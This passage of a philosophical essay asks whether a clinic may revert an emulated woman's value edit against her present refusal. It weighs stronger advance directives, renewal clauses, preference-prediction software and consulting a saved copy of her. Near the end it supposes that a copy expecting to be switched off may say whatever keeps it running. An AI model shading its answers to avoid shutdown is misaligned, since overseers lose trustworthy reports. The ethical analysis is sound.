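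A clinic could try to avoid choosing by adding up everything Ines has wanted over time. Dougherty considers a rule like this, which he calls "overall consent", but he doubts that there is a well-defined way to do the sum and thinks people would find the rule hard to follow. In Ines's case, thirty years of loving music would easily outweigh one year of indifference. But the balance would shift toward indifference the longer the clinic waited, so a clinic that didn't want to act would have an incentive to delay.

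### What could make a directive stronger?

The signer can answer some of these objections by writing more than one sentence. Sharadin, in *Personalized Patient Preference Predictors are Neither Technically Feasible nor Ethically Desirable*, notes that few patients have advance directives and suggests giving people very strong incentives to write them. Ines's clinic can get directives more easily than a hospital can, because it meets every client before the change and can decline to perform the edit until the client has written a detailed one.

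She could begin by describing the refusal she expects and answering it: "You will say that you are calm and don't miss it. I believe you, and I still want it back." This answers the objection that she failed to imagine the edited mind's point of view. The staff can also compare her prediction with the real refusal. They learn little if the edited mind says what she predicted, but if the edited mind gives a different reason, they should find out why. Participants in van Melle and Scholten's interviews similarly said that specific directives give professionals a better sense of when and how to intervene.

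But an answer written in advance doesn't settle the argument, because the edited mind can read it, understand it and still disagree. A father may correctly predict that his daughter will leave law school for the theatre and write down his reply, but that doesn't show that she must stay.

The signer could also name the reasons that should count as new information, such as evidence that reversion harms other emulations, which deals with version D directly. Dougherty points out that irrevocable consent can achieve much of what ordinary revocable consent does if it is conditional. The signer could therefore bind herself against a mere change of taste while allowing the directive to be cancelled if the facts change. The clause should require staff to check the facts, since otherwise a belief as mistaken as Bethany's would cancel the directive.

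The signer can list only the dangers she thinks of, though. A general exception for "anything I would have considered serious" covers the others, but somebody must then judge what she would have considered serious, and the authorisation rule faces the same difficulty. The signer also deliberately left out of the clause the edited mind's main reason in version A, that she prefers her present life. The edited mind can still ask why the signer was entitled to exclude it.

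The signer's best answer to the charge of ignorance is that she has tried the edit before. Standing and Lawlor defend Ulysses contracts only for people who have already been through a relapse, and a signer who has spent a trial period without her love of music would meet a similar condition. But the edited mind also remembers both lives, so a trial only makes the two equal in experience.

Lastly, the directive could require renewal during the edited period, perhaps every three months. Several of van Melle and Scholten's interviewees worried that directives go out of date because nobody reviews them, and one professional said hospital staff need to be able to trust that a directive still matches the patient's wishes. Renewal would also help Ines. If the edited mind confirmed the directive in March, June and September, the directive would no longer be supported only by someone with different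 values. A refusal in December would then be surprising, and the staff would have good reason to ask what had happened since September.

Renewal works less well if she declines to renew the directive in March. The clinic must then decide whether the directive lapses. If it lapses, the edited mind can cancel it by doing nothing, and the signer has no more protection than under the refusal rule. If it remains in force, renewal only served to collect evidence. Even three confirmations would be earlier consent, and on Dougherty's principle a competent refusal at the time of the reversal overrides earlier consent.

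A directive with all four features would be much clearer and better informed than the one Ines signed. Following the directive rule would then be less reckless, and the authorisation rule would be easier to apply. The verdict in version A would stay the same under the refusal rule and the capacity rule, because neither depends on the quality of the directive.

### Asking a copy of the signer

The clinic could save a copy of Ines just before the edit, which it couldn't do with a human patient. At the end of the year, the staff could start the copy, explain what has happened and ask what it wants them to do.

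Researchers have proposed software that would do something similar for patients who can no longer decide and have left no instructions. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes an early version, which Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed in 2014. It would estimate a patient's wishes from surveys of other people, using characteristics such as age, education and religion. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues proposed a more individual version. They would further train a language model on material by or about the patient, such as emails and health records, and ask it what the patient would choose.

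This software is at an early stage. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues say they have not yet completed a detailed prototype. Another group has built a comparable system with different methods and reports accuracy of up to 70.6 percent, which is at least as high as typical estimates of human surrogates' accuracy. Earp and colleagues also cite a study in which models used long interviews with 1,052 people to answer survey questions for them. The models matched people's original answers about 85 percent as well as the people themselves did two weeks later.

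Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, objects that the interview study gave its models the transcripts as input, whereas the proposed software would be trained on a patient's writings and lose the record of who said what to whom. She thinks that if the patient's records contain the patient's views on the decision, relatives and doctors should read them directly. If they don't, she thinks the model will fill the gap with patterns from the general population while sounding like the patient. She would instead use AI to find relevant statements and quote them with their date and context.

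The clinic should take that advice before it starts any copy. Ines discussed the edit with the staff for hours and probably wrote to her sister about it, and those records may show how she felt about risks to her other feelings. A copy could then explain remarks that the records leave unclear, because it remembers whether she was joking. The copy has not lived through Ines's year, so asking it also avoids a problem that Earp and colleagues describe for recovered patients, whose illness may have changed them so much that their answers no longer reflect what they wanted before.

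The staff would still have to decide what to ask the copy. Earp and colleagues hold that software should identify the treatment that fits a patient's deeper values, even if she would have chosen differently out of fear. A morbid fear of needles, for example, is not a good reason to withhold an intravenous drug from someone who can no longer object. The copy dates from the evening before the procedure, when Ines may have been anxious about losing music. If it insists on reversion despite the risk in version D, the staff should find out whether that is its considered view or a result of that anxiety.

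They should also distinguish what the signer decided from what the copy decides now. If the copy learns about the coldness towards her sister and says, "I never meant to allow that," it is helping to interpret the directive. But if it says it would accept the coldness in return for another year of good research, it is making a new decision.

### Would a perfect prediction have authority?

Suppose the copy reports with complete accuracy what the signer would say. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* explains that deciding for an incapacitated patient involves first finding out what the patient would have chosen in the present circumstances, and then making the separate moral claim that others should act on that choice. A perfect copy completes only the first step. *Substituted Judgment and Uncomfortable Truths* (2025), an editorial on the philosopher Daniel Brudney's work, reports his view that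 in many common situations even asking what the patient would choose may not lead to the morally correct answer.

Writers disagree about whether following the software's predictions respects a patient's autonomy. Annoni (2024), in *Should artificial intelligence guide surrogate decisions in healthcare?*, argues that respecting autonomy involves more than delivering the "right" treatment, and he warns against treating choices that a patient never made as exercises of her agency. If a good guess about a competent patient's values were enough to respect her autonomy, doctors could give her a placebo without telling her, provided they reasonably believed she would prefer it. Annoni thinks the software could still be worthwhile because it might honour a patient's identity and ease the burden on relatives.

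In *Respecting formerly autonomous persons*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025) reply that respect for autonomy takes different forms in different circumstances. A competent patient's current choice has clear priority, so the placebo would be wrong however well it suited her. When a patient can't choose and has left no directive, acting on a good prediction of her earlier values shows more respect for the person she was than acting on other people's view of her interests.

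This dispute may arise partly because "autonomy" has two meanings. Schwan, a bioethicist at Case Western Reserve University, distinguishes authenticity, a choice's fit with a person's commitments, from sovereignty, the person's control over what is hers to control. *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, a survey of German doctors, applies the distinction to prediction software. An accurate prediction can make a decision more authentic, but it doesn't help the patient form and express her own decision.

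In version A, it hardly matters whether Annoni or Earp and colleagues are right. Annoni thinks a prediction is no substitute for a patient's own decision, and Earp and colleagues think predictions matter only when the patient can't decide. The edited mind can decide, so neither view permits the clinic to use the copy's answer against her. That answer is also predictable, because the copy loves music and will ask the staff to restore that love, as the signer already did in writing.

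The signer's defenders might say that the copy is better than a prediction because it is the signer, speaking today. But once it is running, it is a separate mind with its own future. It would go on loving music whatever the clinic did to Ines, and would not have to live with the result of a reversion. It knows what the signer wanted because it shares a past with Ines, but that past doesn't entitle it to consent to a procedure on someone else. If it did, a copy of the edited mind, saved just before reversion, could also authorise the clinic to edit the restored mind again.

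The signer could appoint the copy as her representative, much as people appoint a relative to make medical decisions for them. That would be useful in version C, where somebody has to decide for Ines and few candidates would know her better, but in version A she doesn't need a representative.

Starting a copy also creates another mind whose interests count, and the clinic would have to decide beforehand what happens to the copy after it answers. A copy that expects the staff to switch it off may say whatever it thinks will keep it running.

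If the clinic consults a copy, it should let Ines put her case to the copy in person. The copy might still insist on reversion, leaving the two wishes in conflict. But it might hear about her year and say that the staff should leave her alone. That would be a strong reason to stop even under the directive rule, because the clinic would be forcing a procedure on Ines for the sake of a signer who, on the best available evidence, would no longer ask for it.
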